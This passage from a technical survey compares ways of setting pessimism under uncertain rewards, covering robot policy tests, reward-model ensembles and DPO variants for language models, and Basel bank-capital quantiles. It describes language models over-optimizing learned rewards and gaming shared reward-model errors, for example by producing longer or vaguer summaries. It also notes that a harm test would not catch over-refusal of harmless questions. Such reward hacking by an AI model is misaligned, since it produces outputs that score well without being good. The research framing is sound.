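With λ = 0.8 and alpha = 0.95, a hypothesis in the tail, where the robot currently does badly, has a weight of 4.8, six times the 0.8 given to an equally probable hypothesis outside it. The tail has only 5% of the probability, so it supplies about a quarter of the total weight. The robot needs no extra runs, because it can score the same run under any number of hypotheses, and calculating a score usually takes far less time than running a robot.

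The published formula gives the hypothesis at the edge of the tail its full probability, even when only part of that probability belongs in the tail. In the gray-ground test, for example, Javed and colleagues set alpha to 0.96. The tail holds 4% of the probability, but the worst hypothesis alone has 5%, so it gets 1.25 times the weight it should. This makes the method slightly more pessimistic than λ implies. A program can avoid this by counting only the part of the edge hypothesis's probability that fits in the tail.

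### When only the tail counts

In the gray-ground test, the policy that Javed and colleagues trained with λ = 0 had a lower average and a lower tail average than the one they trained with λ = 0.2. By definition, the policy that maximizes the objective at λ = 0 has the highest possible tail average, so the training at λ = 0 failed to find it.

The two-hypothesis machine shows how this can happen. If the factory repairs slightly less often than 5 times out of 8, the first hypothesis is the worst, and the gradient pushes towards more repairs. If it repairs slightly more often than that, the second hypothesis is the worst, and the gradient pushes equally hard towards fewer. The push doesn't weaken as the policy approaches the best repair rate, so the policy keeps overshooting unless the steps shrink. Errors in the estimated values can also make the program pick the wrong hypothesis as the worst.

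The tail's abrupt edge, which Javed and colleagues suspected of causing the instability, may not fully explain it. In their cart-and-pole test, the exponential measure, which has no such edge, was only about as stable as the tail measure.

Methods that apply the tail average to random variation in outcomes under a known reward have a related problem. They learn only from the worst runs, so the policy may improve slowly. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) calls this "blindness to success", and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) is a recent attempt to improve this training. PG-BROIL learns from every run, but at λ = 0 it ignores every hypothesis outside the tail. A small positive λ gives some weight to the average over all hypotheses, which can help even a designer who cares only about the tail.

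### Later methods

Much of the later work applies the same mathematics to other kinds of uncertainty. The most similar method comes from Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*. Their agent has a posterior over how its environment behaves and can use a wide range of coherent risk measures, not only the tail average. At each step, the program finds the probabilities an adversary would choose within the measure's limits, then improves the policy under those probabilities. For the tail average, this gives a weight of 1/q to each hypothesis in the tail and zero to the rest, as PG-BROIL does at λ = 0.

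Wang and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence, with an error bound proportional to 1/√T + 1/√r, where T is the number of updates and r is the number of samples per update. Halving the bound takes four times as many updates, each with four times as many samples. For a fixed set of data, they prove only that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

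Their method improves whole policies because ordinary step-by-step planning doesn't work for this kind of objective. Wang and Zhou make step-by-step planning work by applying the tail average separately at each step, as if the agent drew a new hypothesis each time. This would be a poor model of an uncertain objective. For example, suppose a plan's two steps are worth −10 and then +10 under one hypothesis, and +10 and then −10 under another that is equally likely. The plan is worth 0 under either hypothesis, but with q = 50% the step-by-step rule scores it at −20.

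*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to addressing uncertain objectives, since its agent learns its reward from people's feedback, some of it corrupted. But it measures tail risk over the outcomes under a given reward, not over the reward hypotheses. The 2026 grid-map experiments by Bajgar and colleagues use BROIL's objective with all the weight on the tail.

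### Tests on three tasks

Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with five other methods on tasks where the agent had only a few comparisons between demonstrations. The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which infers the same kind of posterior over rewards but maximizes the average reward. For TrashBot, a trash-collecting task, they averaged results over ten training runs, each with 100 test episodes. For Reacher, a simulated robot arm with an uncertain region on its table, they used three training runs.

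| | PG-BROIL | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| TrashBot: steps on gray ground | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Reacher: steps in the uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 |

In the video game Atari Boxing, the score is hits landed minus hits received. PG-BROIL averaged 23.9, and none of the other five methods averaged more than 1.7. The average reward function gave a high weight to landing hits and little weight to the risk of being hit, so an agent that followed it stayed close to its opponent.

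Some of these gains are less certain than others. The lead at the Reacher target is small compared with the standard deviation between episodes, which was more than 60 steps for both methods. For TrashBot, an appendix reports another result after the same amount of training, with 9.2 pieces of trash and 2.0 steps on gray ground. That result still shows the large gain in trash, but not the advantage on gray ground.

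Caution increased the amount of trash collected, even though it is supposed to reduce the average return, because of how the learned rewards weighted white ground. The average reward function gave about equal weight to picking up trash and to being on white ground, so a robot could earn a high reward by staying on white ground. But many of the individual hypotheses gave white ground a negative weight, so the cautious robot couldn't rely on it and had to collect trash.

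No policy can get a higher average reward across the hypotheses in the posterior than one that truly maximizes that average. These tests scored each policy under one true reward, in tasks chosen because the demonstrations were ambiguous. In TrashBot, the evidence suggested that white ground was valuable when it didn't matter, and caution protected the robot from that mistake. If white ground had really been valuable, the same caution would have reduced its reward. The results show that pessimism can help a lot when the evidence is misleading, but they don't show how often that happens.

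### A weight chosen after the test

The reported values of λ were 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for Boxing. Javed and colleagues say they report the best λ for TrashBot and Boxing. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 8.4 against 1.6, even though choosing the best of several settings favours lucky results. A more serious problem is that the best λ is judged by the trash collected or the game score, which depends on the true objective. An agent with an uncertain objective has no such score, and a designer who had one could train the agent on it.

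The three settings also represent very different levels of pessimism, as the weights from step 4 of the algorithm show:

| Task | Alpha | λ | Weight in the tail | Weight elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 24 |
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.15 | 8.65 | 0.15 | 58 |

The posterior in these tests had only 20 samples, so the tail contained one hypothesis at alpha = 0.95 and two at alpha = 0.9. When alpha was 0.8 or lower, λ had almost no effect on behaviour. Replacing the tail average with the exponential measure moved the best λ for TrashBot from 0.8 to 0.7.

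The same λ can produce cautious behaviour in one task and risky behaviour in another, even at a similar alpha. In the cart-and-pole test, the reward is the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number b, which is equally likely to be −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 or 0.2. Leaving aside the need to balance the pole, a position one unit left of centre is worth 0.4 on average and −0.2 in the worst case, while the centre is always worth 0. At alpha = 0.95, an exact solver would move the cart left whenever λ is above 1/3. On the gray ground at alpha = 0.96, with going round worth 0, the robot crosses only when λ is above 0.99. At λ = 0.8, then, the cart moves to the risky side but the robot goes round. A λ that worked well in one task is therefore a poor guide to choosing λ for another.

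Ruan and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation, fitting a policy to some of the sampled rewards and scoring it on others. This doesn't require knowing the true reward. But the designer still has to decide whether to score by the average, VaR at 5% or VaR at 15%, and each can favour a different setting.

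## What pessimism does when language models are trained on learned rewards

Researchers have varied the level of pessimism about a reward more often with language models than with robots. In the language model work, the reward comes from a reward model, and any method that looks for high-scoring answers will also find answers that the reward model scores too high.

### Over-optimization

The simplest such method is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and the reward model scores them correctly. But one answer in 1,000 has some feature that fools the reward model, so it scores 2 although it is worth 0. The selected answer then has these averages:

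| Answers per question (N) | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

As the number of answers searched increases from 100 to 1,000, the score rises by half and the quality falls by more than half. This is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. It is worse than the ordinary optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option is only less good than expected, because searching longer leads to a worse answer.

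Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Developers usually limit this by penalizing departures from the original model. They divide the trained model's probability for an answer by the original model's, then subtract β times the logarithm of that ratio from the answer's score. A large β limits over-optimization, but it also limits real improvement.

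### Average, minimum and variance penalty

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

| Rule | Combined score of an answer |
|---|---|
| Average | mean of the scores |
| Minimum | lowest score |
| Variance penalty | mean of the scores − k × their variance |

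Averaging the reward models' scores is not pessimistic. If one model in five overrates an answer by 10 points and the others are accurate, the average is 2 points too high. Taking the minimum avoids overrating an answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The minimum has no parameter to tune, but a larger ensemble makes it more pessimistic, because the lowest of ten scores is usually further below the mean than the lowest of three.

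Human ratings are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a setup from 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large reward model stands in for people. This model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, each with a different random seed. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. The large model then scored the final answers.

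In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved on single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still over-optimized, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, but stopping it also required a small penalty (β = 0.01) for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

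The variance among the reward models' scores helps explain the difference. When Coste and colleagues trained on the average of five reward models' scores with noisy labels, the variance grew by about 2.5 times, which suggests that the language model was moving towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With a variance penalty of k = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

For best-of-N selection they reported k = 0.5 because it performed best as judged by the stand-in, so this level, like the λ values in the robot tests, came from a score that reflects the true objective. The choice mattered little here, since most of the values they tried worked well. They warn that the minimum can be conservative enough to reduce quality, but in these experiments too strong a pull towards the original model did more damage than too much pessimism.

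### Mistakes that all the models share

The results were less encouraging when Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a stand-in. On a task of summarizing online posts, they used a larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, to compare the selected summaries with ones from the original model. Summaries selected with a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% when they averaged the scores of five reward models from one pretraining run, and 90% when the five were pretrained separately.

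Most of this gain came from using more varied models, and pessimism added little. The researchers also tried the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, and found only small differences. The plain average was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was worst overall, although the conservative rules did slightly better with small reward models on the summarization task. The researchers fixed the penalty at one standard deviation and did not search for a better level.

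None of the reward model ensembles stopped the language model from exploiting mistakes that their members shared. List-style answers became more common, and summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. When the reward measured the factual accuracy of news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Vague summaries contain fewer statements that could be wrong, and every reward model scored them highly.

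Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem consistent with this. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average reward approaches the policy that is best for the models' shared mean reward. If that mean is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

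The same problem affects the judge. When the researchers replaced the larger reward model with a general language model that had never seen the preference data, they found more over-optimization. A developer who tunes k with a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models will therefore tend to choose too little pessimism.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of possible scores r for one answer, for example the scores from an ensemble. An adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the answer look worse. The adversary has to pay for this, and the price is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

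effective reward = min over Q of [ E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q, p) ].

The solution takes three steps:

1. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β), which favours low scores, and then divides by C = E_p(exp(−r/β)) so that the probabilities sum to one.
2. KL(Q, p) is the average of ln(Q/p) under Q. For this choice, ln(Q/p) = −r/β − ln C, so the price is β × KL = −E_Q(r) − β ln C.
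3. Adding E_Q(r) cancels the first part of the price and leaves −β ln C.

The result is

effective reward = −β × ln E_p(exp(−r/β)),

which is the exponential measure with θ = 1/β, and it has the same strengths and faults. The adversary behind the tail average faces a fixed cap on how much it can raise any probability, whereas this one can raise a probability as far as it likes if it pays.

When β is very large, the adversary barely changes p, so the effective reward is close to the average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can change p freely and puts all the probability on the lowest score, so the effective reward approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with k = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance penalty is an approximation that leaves out skew and finer details of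 the shape.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect answer a high score while two flag it. If the eight score it +2 and the two score it −2, the average is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Probability the adversary gives to the two low scores | Effective reward | Variance penalty, k = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
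| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | −1.20 | −1.36 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −1.84 | −11.60 |

An ordinary answer that all ten models score at 1 ranks below the suspect answer under the average and at β = 10, but above it at β = 2 or below. Which ranking is right depends on why two of the models gave the suspect answer low scores. If those scores reflect a real fault, the average wrongly selects the suspect answer, but if they are just noise, the minimum rejects the better answer.

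The variance penalty is too mild at β = 2 and β = 1 because it ignores the skew towards low scores. Once β falls below 0.4, the penalty pushes the answer's score below −2, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores and therefore lower than any weighted average of them. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for ensembles of the usual size, which are too small to estimate the finer shape of the distribution.

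Their derivation contains no experiments, and it doesn't show that pessimism is correct. If a designer instead treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages that over p, similar algebra gives +β × ln E_p(exp(r/β)), which is optimistic. At β = 2 it scores the suspect answer at 1.62, above the average of 1.2. The pessimism comes entirely from assuming an adversary, which is reasonable when the search keeps finding answers that the reward models overrate.

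The adversary's β also doesn't have to equal the β that controls how strongly training pulls the model towards the original. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity. Whether k = 1/(2β) is a good way to choose the level of pessimism is a separate question.

### A tail average with a level from a robot task

Hahami and colleagues suggest replacing the exponential formula with the tail average for distributions with heavy tails, where the formula becomes unstable. Xu and colleagues had already trained language models to maximize the average of the worst 10% of their estimated returns, using a reward model that is less certain about rarely compared behaviour.

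The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harm, giving priority to safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the trained models with the originals on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. The table shows how often each trained model won. The researchers also paired a risk-averse policy with distributional preference learning, another method that learns a distribution of rewards.

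| | 1.1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on human feedback | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Distributional preference learning | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 61.1% | 65.7% |

With 280 prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The two cautious methods probably beat ordinary training, but the differences between them could easily be luck.

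The 10% came from a simulated four-legged robot. It had to walk to a target, and random disturbances affected its movements in a region along the way. Xu and colleagues tried four tail shares:

| Tail share (q) | Average reward | Average of the worst 10% of runs | Steps in the risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no pessimism) | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| 20% | −1,993 | −2,539 | 30 |
| 10% | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |
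| 5% | −2,084 | −2,420 | 19 |

Moving from no pessimism to q = 10% lowered the average reward by 128 and raised the average of the worst 10% of runs by 420. Lowering q to 5% made both averages worse, although the robot spent slightly less time in the risky region. The researchers chose 10% as a balance and reused it in their other experiments, including those with language models. The test favours that value because it scores the worst 10% of runs, which a policy with q = 10% is meant to improve.

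Neither the robot nor the language-model test shows how cautious a language model should be. All the test's prompts came from categories of harm, where refusing is often the best response, so the test wouldn't penalize a model that also refused harmless questions. In one example, the ordinary model explained how to falsify a passport, while the cautious one declined and suggested asking on Quora or Reddit.

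### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimism needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adds a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The second network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of uncertainty. Best-of-N selection then subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

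One test of the method used a 3-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy reached 79.3% at the best N and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

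Yu and colleagues also varied the weight on the penalty. At a weight of 0, the method uses only the reward model, and at 1 it ignores the reward model and picks the most familiar-looking answer. In the random version, shown for comparison, the second network learned to predict a random network's output instead.

| Weight on the penalty | Best accuracy at any N | Best, random version | Accuracy at N = 512 | N = 512, random version |
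|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

A weight of 0.8 gave the best accuracy, and raising it to 1 lowered accuracy by about one point. In the random version, every increase in the weight lowered the best accuracy. How much pessimism lowered accuracy therefore depended less on the weight than on whether the measure of doubt was high where the reward model was wrong. Larger versions of the second network predicted the activations with about half the error, but they were worse at spotting unusual answers because they predicted the activations for those answers well too.

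Outside GSM8K, more pessimism worked even better. Yu and colleagues tested the same second network on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems. At N = 512, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the combination, and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The penalty alone also did best on a set of harder mathematics problems. A weight tuned on GSM8K would have relied too much on a reward model that was no longer useful. The researchers accept that the best weight depends on the task and the reward model, but finding it required problems with known answers.

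The penalty favours typical answers, which helps when they are usually correct and in the required format. But it would count as heavily against a new, correct solution as against an equally unusual wrong one, much as the robot in "Inverse Reward Design" would avoid a pot of gold.

Liu and colleagues make best-of-N pessimistic by calculating a confidence interval for each answer's reward and picking the answer whose interval has the highest lower end. The confidence level sets how pessimistic the method is. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best available answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of human comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If it isn't, the intervals can narrow around the wrong value.

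### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization trains the language model without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more probable and rejected answers less probable relative to the original model. The trained model still implies a reward for each answer, so over-optimization can occur. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the question.

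Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the minimum rule to these implied rewards. They split the preference data into L parts, train one version of the model on each part, and make the probability of an answer proportional to the lowest probability that any version gives it. Leaving aside a correction that puts the versions on a common zero, two versions and two answers would combine like this:

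| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Version 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Lowest | 20% | 40% |
| Rescaled to sum to 100% | 33% | 67% |

The tests used models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether the trained model's answer beat the original model's on each of 805 prompts. With ordinary direct preference optimization, the win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped significantly. With the minimum rule and enough versions, it rose and then levelled off. At each method's best point, the minimum rule had a win rate of 76.1% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 87.2% on a Mistral model with 7 billion. The better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

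The level of pessimism here is set by L, the number of versions. Barla and colleagues compared win rates with L set to 2, 3 and 4. Three versions were enough for the Llama model and two for the models with 7 billion parameters, and adding more made two of those smaller models worse. Pessimism may not be the only reason, since each version also learns from less data as L rises.

Under their theory, L should be the smallest number of versions that makes the combined estimate reliably pessimistic, and a formula gives a number that is large enough. For one question with 20 possible answers and a 95% guarantee, that number is 32. In a simulation with one question and 20 answers, three versions worked best and larger numbers slowed learning.

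Too much pessimism also made answers slow to generate. The exact method draws an answer from one version and is less likely to keep it the more the versions disagree. As training continued, the versions disagreed so much that the program rejected nearly every answer. Producing and judging the answers to the 805 prompts took about 80 hours on one graphics processor. Most of the large tests used a faster approximation, which applies the minimum to each word or word fragment in turn and took about 1.25 hours.

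Barla and colleagues also tried a milder rule, which replaces the lowest probability with the average minus η standard deviations. Their guarantee holds for η = √(L − 1), or about 1.7 for four versions. At that value, the rule is at least as pessimistic as using the lowest probability. In practice, η = 0.1 worked better.

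## How bank regulators chose and tested their quantile

The robot and language-model studies mostly found a level of pessimism by trying several and keeping the one that worked best. Bank regulators had to pick a quantile in advance and defend it, because nobody can run the world's banks at 95% and then again at 99% to compare the results.

Value at risk (VaR) helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank's traders hold shares, bonds and currencies whose prices change daily, and the rule sets how large a loss the capital must cover. Banks express VaR as a positive number, so a higher VaR means more risk.

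### A "relatively conservative" 99%

In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, proposed one standard formula for trading risk. Banks replied that their own models were more accurate. The Committee therefore gave fifteen banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for its ten-day VaR at 99%. According to the Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995), the answers differed widely. Even after the Committee allowed for data-entry problems and different treatments of options, only slightly more than half were close together. The banks had all used the same quantile, but with different lengths of price history and different ways of adding up risks.

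According to the same paper, banks were using levels between 90% and 99%, and the Committee chose 99% because it thought it prudent to require a "common and relatively conservative" level. It offered no estimate of what a bank failure or extra capital costs.

Many firms used 95% internally. J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics method, published in 1994, used 95% over one day. That level suits a trading desk, which wants to find out quickly if its model is wrong, while a regulator cares more about whether the bank survives. At 95%, the desk's losses should exceed VaR on about 12 days a year, compared with only two or three at 99%.

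The Committee chose ten days because a bank may be unable to sell quickly in a bad market, and because some risks in options appear only when prices move a lot. Under the final rule, a bank must hold the higher of yesterday's VaR and its average VaR over the past 60 business days multiplied by at least three (Basel Committee, *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks*, 1996).

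The multiplier covers weaknesses in the models. For example, real losses have fatter tails than the models assume, and the past may be a poor guide to the future. Banks objected that three was too high, but the Committee kept it, calling it "appropriate and reasonable". It had already conceded in 1995 that many of these weaknesses were very hard to quantify, and that even with good figures someone would still have to judge how far to guard against rare events.

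If daily losses are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the choices have these effects:

| Choice | Effect on the required amount |
|---|---|
| 99% instead of 95% | × 1.41 |
| Ten days instead of one | × 3.16 |
| Multiplier of three | × 3 |

Together they make the requirement about 13 times a one-day VaR at 95%, and the quantile contributes the least.

A year later, Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave a fuller rationale in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*. They note that a year has about 26 ten-day periods, so a bank that held exactly its 99% VaR would lose more than its required capital about once every four years. That could be highly unstable, especially if it happened to many banks at once. Regulators could have required 99.999% instead, but losses that large are too rare for anyone to check the estimates,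 and Hendricks and Hirtle thought such a level would give a false sense of precision. They report that banks' actual trading results and stress tests supported a multiplier of three.

A calculation supports their point about precision. If losses are normal, three times the 99% VaR is about 7 standard deviations, and a ten-day loss that large should happen about once in 26 billion years. If losses instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, they should exceed three times the 99% VaR about once in 90 years. The confidence level implied by the rule therefore depends heavily on the tail of the distribution, which nobody can measure well.

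### From 99% VaR to a 97.5% tail average

Banks' capital proved too small in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing VaR with the tail average, because VaR doesn't reflect how large the losses in the tail are. It also proposed lowering the level from 99% to 97.5%. According to the Committee, this would give "a broadly similar level of risk capture", with generally more stable results and often less sensitivity to extreme observations. The new level was therefore set to roughly match the old one, so the justification for 97.5% depends on the justification for 99%.

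For a normal distribution, the tail average at 97.5% is almost the same as VaR at 99%. The tail average is the height of the bell curve at the quantile divided by the tail share, which is 0.05845/0.025 = 2.338 standard deviations at 97.5%. VaR at 99% is 2.326 standard deviations.

Real returns have fatter tails. Most financial assets have a tail index between 3 and 5, and for a Student t distribution the tail index equals the number of degrees of freedom. The table gives both measures in standard deviations, along with the typical error, as a percentage of the true value, when a bank estimates each from 1,000 independent observations. The errors are calculated from standard large-sample formulas.

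| Distribution of losses | VaR at 99% | Tail average at 97.5% | Error of VaR | Error of tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 2.61 | 2.73 | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.62 | 2.91 | 11.7% | 14.3% |

The claim of similar risk capture is fairly accurate, since the new measure is only 11% higher even with three degrees of freedom. *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013) also found a gap of 10% or less for fat-tailed losses.

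The claim that the tail average is more stable than VaR is weaker. The tail average is more stable if losses are normal, about equally stable if they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and less stable with three. *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* also found that its own tail-average forecasts were more volatile than its VaR forecasts. *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall* cites earlier work in which VaR estimates were more accurate for fat-tailed losses when both measures used the same level. It adds that lowering the level to 97.5% should help the tail average somewhat. The claim that the tail average is less sensitive to outliers is also doubtful. In 250 days of data, the worst 2.5% is about six days, so doubling the worst loss noticeably raises the tail average but doesn't change a VaR read from the second- or third-worst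 day.

The translation can fail completely for an agent's reward hypotheses, which often form a short list with a few very bad entries. Suppose two actions each normally gain 1 point. One has a 1.2% chance of losing 100, and the other has a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. Written as rewards, their scores are:

| | VaR at 99% | Tail average at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% chance of losing 100 | −100 | −47 |
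| 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 | +1 | −199 |

Switching measures makes the first action look about half as bad and the second look far worse. A designer who borrows 97.5% because it is equivalent to 99% assumes smooth tails, which the hypotheses may not have.

### Measuring risk from the worst year on record

Banks calculated VaR under the 1996 rule from recent prices, so it was low after a calm period. The Committee concluded that this had left banks with too little capital when the crisis began, and that requirements then rose sharply when capital was hardest to raise.

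In response, the Basel 2.5 package added a second charge, called stressed VaR. To calculate it, a bank applies its usual model to its current portfolio, but with prices from a continuous 12-month period of severe stress (Chen 2014, *Measuring market risk under the Basel accords*). The 2013 proposal dropped the unstressed measure and based the whole requirement on the 12 months that would have been worst for the bank's current portfolio, chosen from a period going back to at least 2005.

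Many of today's products have no prices going back that far. The bank therefore calculates the stressed tail average with a reduced set of prices that have a long history, then scales it up:

stressed tail average = reduced set, stressed × (full set, current ÷ reduced set, current).

If the reduced set gives 30 million in the stressed year and 10 million now, and the full set gives 12 million now, the result is 30 × 12/10 = 36 million. The method assumes that the missing prices would add the same proportion of risk in a crisis as they do today. The proposal required the reduced set to explain at least 75% of the variation in the full model, a figure the Committee left open to revision.

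In this example, the stressed year triples the requirement. Raising the level of the tail average from 97.5% to 99% would increase the requirement by only 14% if losses were normally distributed. The choice of year can therefore matter much more than the choice of quantile, just as the choice of posterior mattered more than the level of pessimism in Bajgar and colleagues' grid maps.

Stressed data also have a weakness, because the next crisis may hit different assets. Chen gives the example of euro-area government bonds, which fell at a different time from many other assets, so the 2008–2009 data would not have shown how far they could fall.

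The multiplier also mattered more than the quantile. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2015), an interim impact study, compared the old and new model-based requirements at 36 banks, leaving out the risk that borrowers default. The median bank's requirement rose by 26% when both measures had the same multiplier, but fell by 58% when the old measure kept its multiplier of three and the new one had none. The final standard of January 2016 set the new multiplier at 1.5.

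### What insurers use

Insurance regulators chose other numbers. The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its VaR at 99.5% over one year. The Swiss Solvency Test uses a tail average at 99%, also over one year. If losses are normally distributed, the Swiss measure is only 3% higher (2.67 standard deviations against 2.58), but if they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 20% higher.

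The insurers' 99.5% level is much stricter than the banks' 99%, mainly because it covers losses over one year rather than ten days. A loss beyond the insurers' level should occur once in 200 years, and a loss beyond the banks' level about once in four years. A long horizon makes sense for an insurer because its promises to customers can run for decades and it can't quickly sell them.

The banks' multiplier doesn't make the two rules equivalent. If losses are normally distributed, three times the ten-day VaR covers the losses in all but about one in 670 billion ten-day periods. But if a bank kept the same positions for a year, the spread of its losses would grow by a factor of about √26, or 5.1, and the same capital would cover the losses in only about 91% of possible years. A confidence level therefore means little without the period it covers and what the bank can do during that period.

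### Counting breaches

A bank's VaR is a forecast, so supervisors can test it against what happens. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the method. Each day the bank calculates its one-day VaR at 99%, and it later counts the days in the past year, about 250, on which it lost more than that. An accurate model should produce 2.5 such breaches on average. The count puts the bank in one of three zones:

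| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | usually none |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | the bank explains itself, and the multiplier usually rises |
| Red | 10 or more | the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong |

The increases are based on the quantile. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. For normal losses, VaR at 99% is about 1.14 times VaR at 98%, so the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4 to make up the difference. With enough breaches, it reaches 4.

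The test has little power to separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more breaches. A model that covers only 98% of days has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone, and one that covers 97% has a 13% chance. If losses are normal, the 97% model understates VaR by about a fifth. The Committee acknowledged that no single threshold would avoid both kinds of error, so it created the yellow zone.

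Supervisors test one-day VaR even though the capital requirement uses ten-day VaR. A year contains only 26 separate ten-day periods, as Hendricks and Hirtle note, and traders change their positions within each one. The test also counts breaches without regard to their size, so a bank with only four in a year stays in the green zone even if it loses a hundred times its VaR each time.

### Why the tail average is harder to score

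Counting breaches shows whether a forecast is wrong, but a supervisor may also want to know which of two forecasts is better. That comparison requires a scoring function, which penalizes each forecast according to what happened. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls a quantity "elicitable" if some scoring function gives the correct forecast a lower average penalty than any other.

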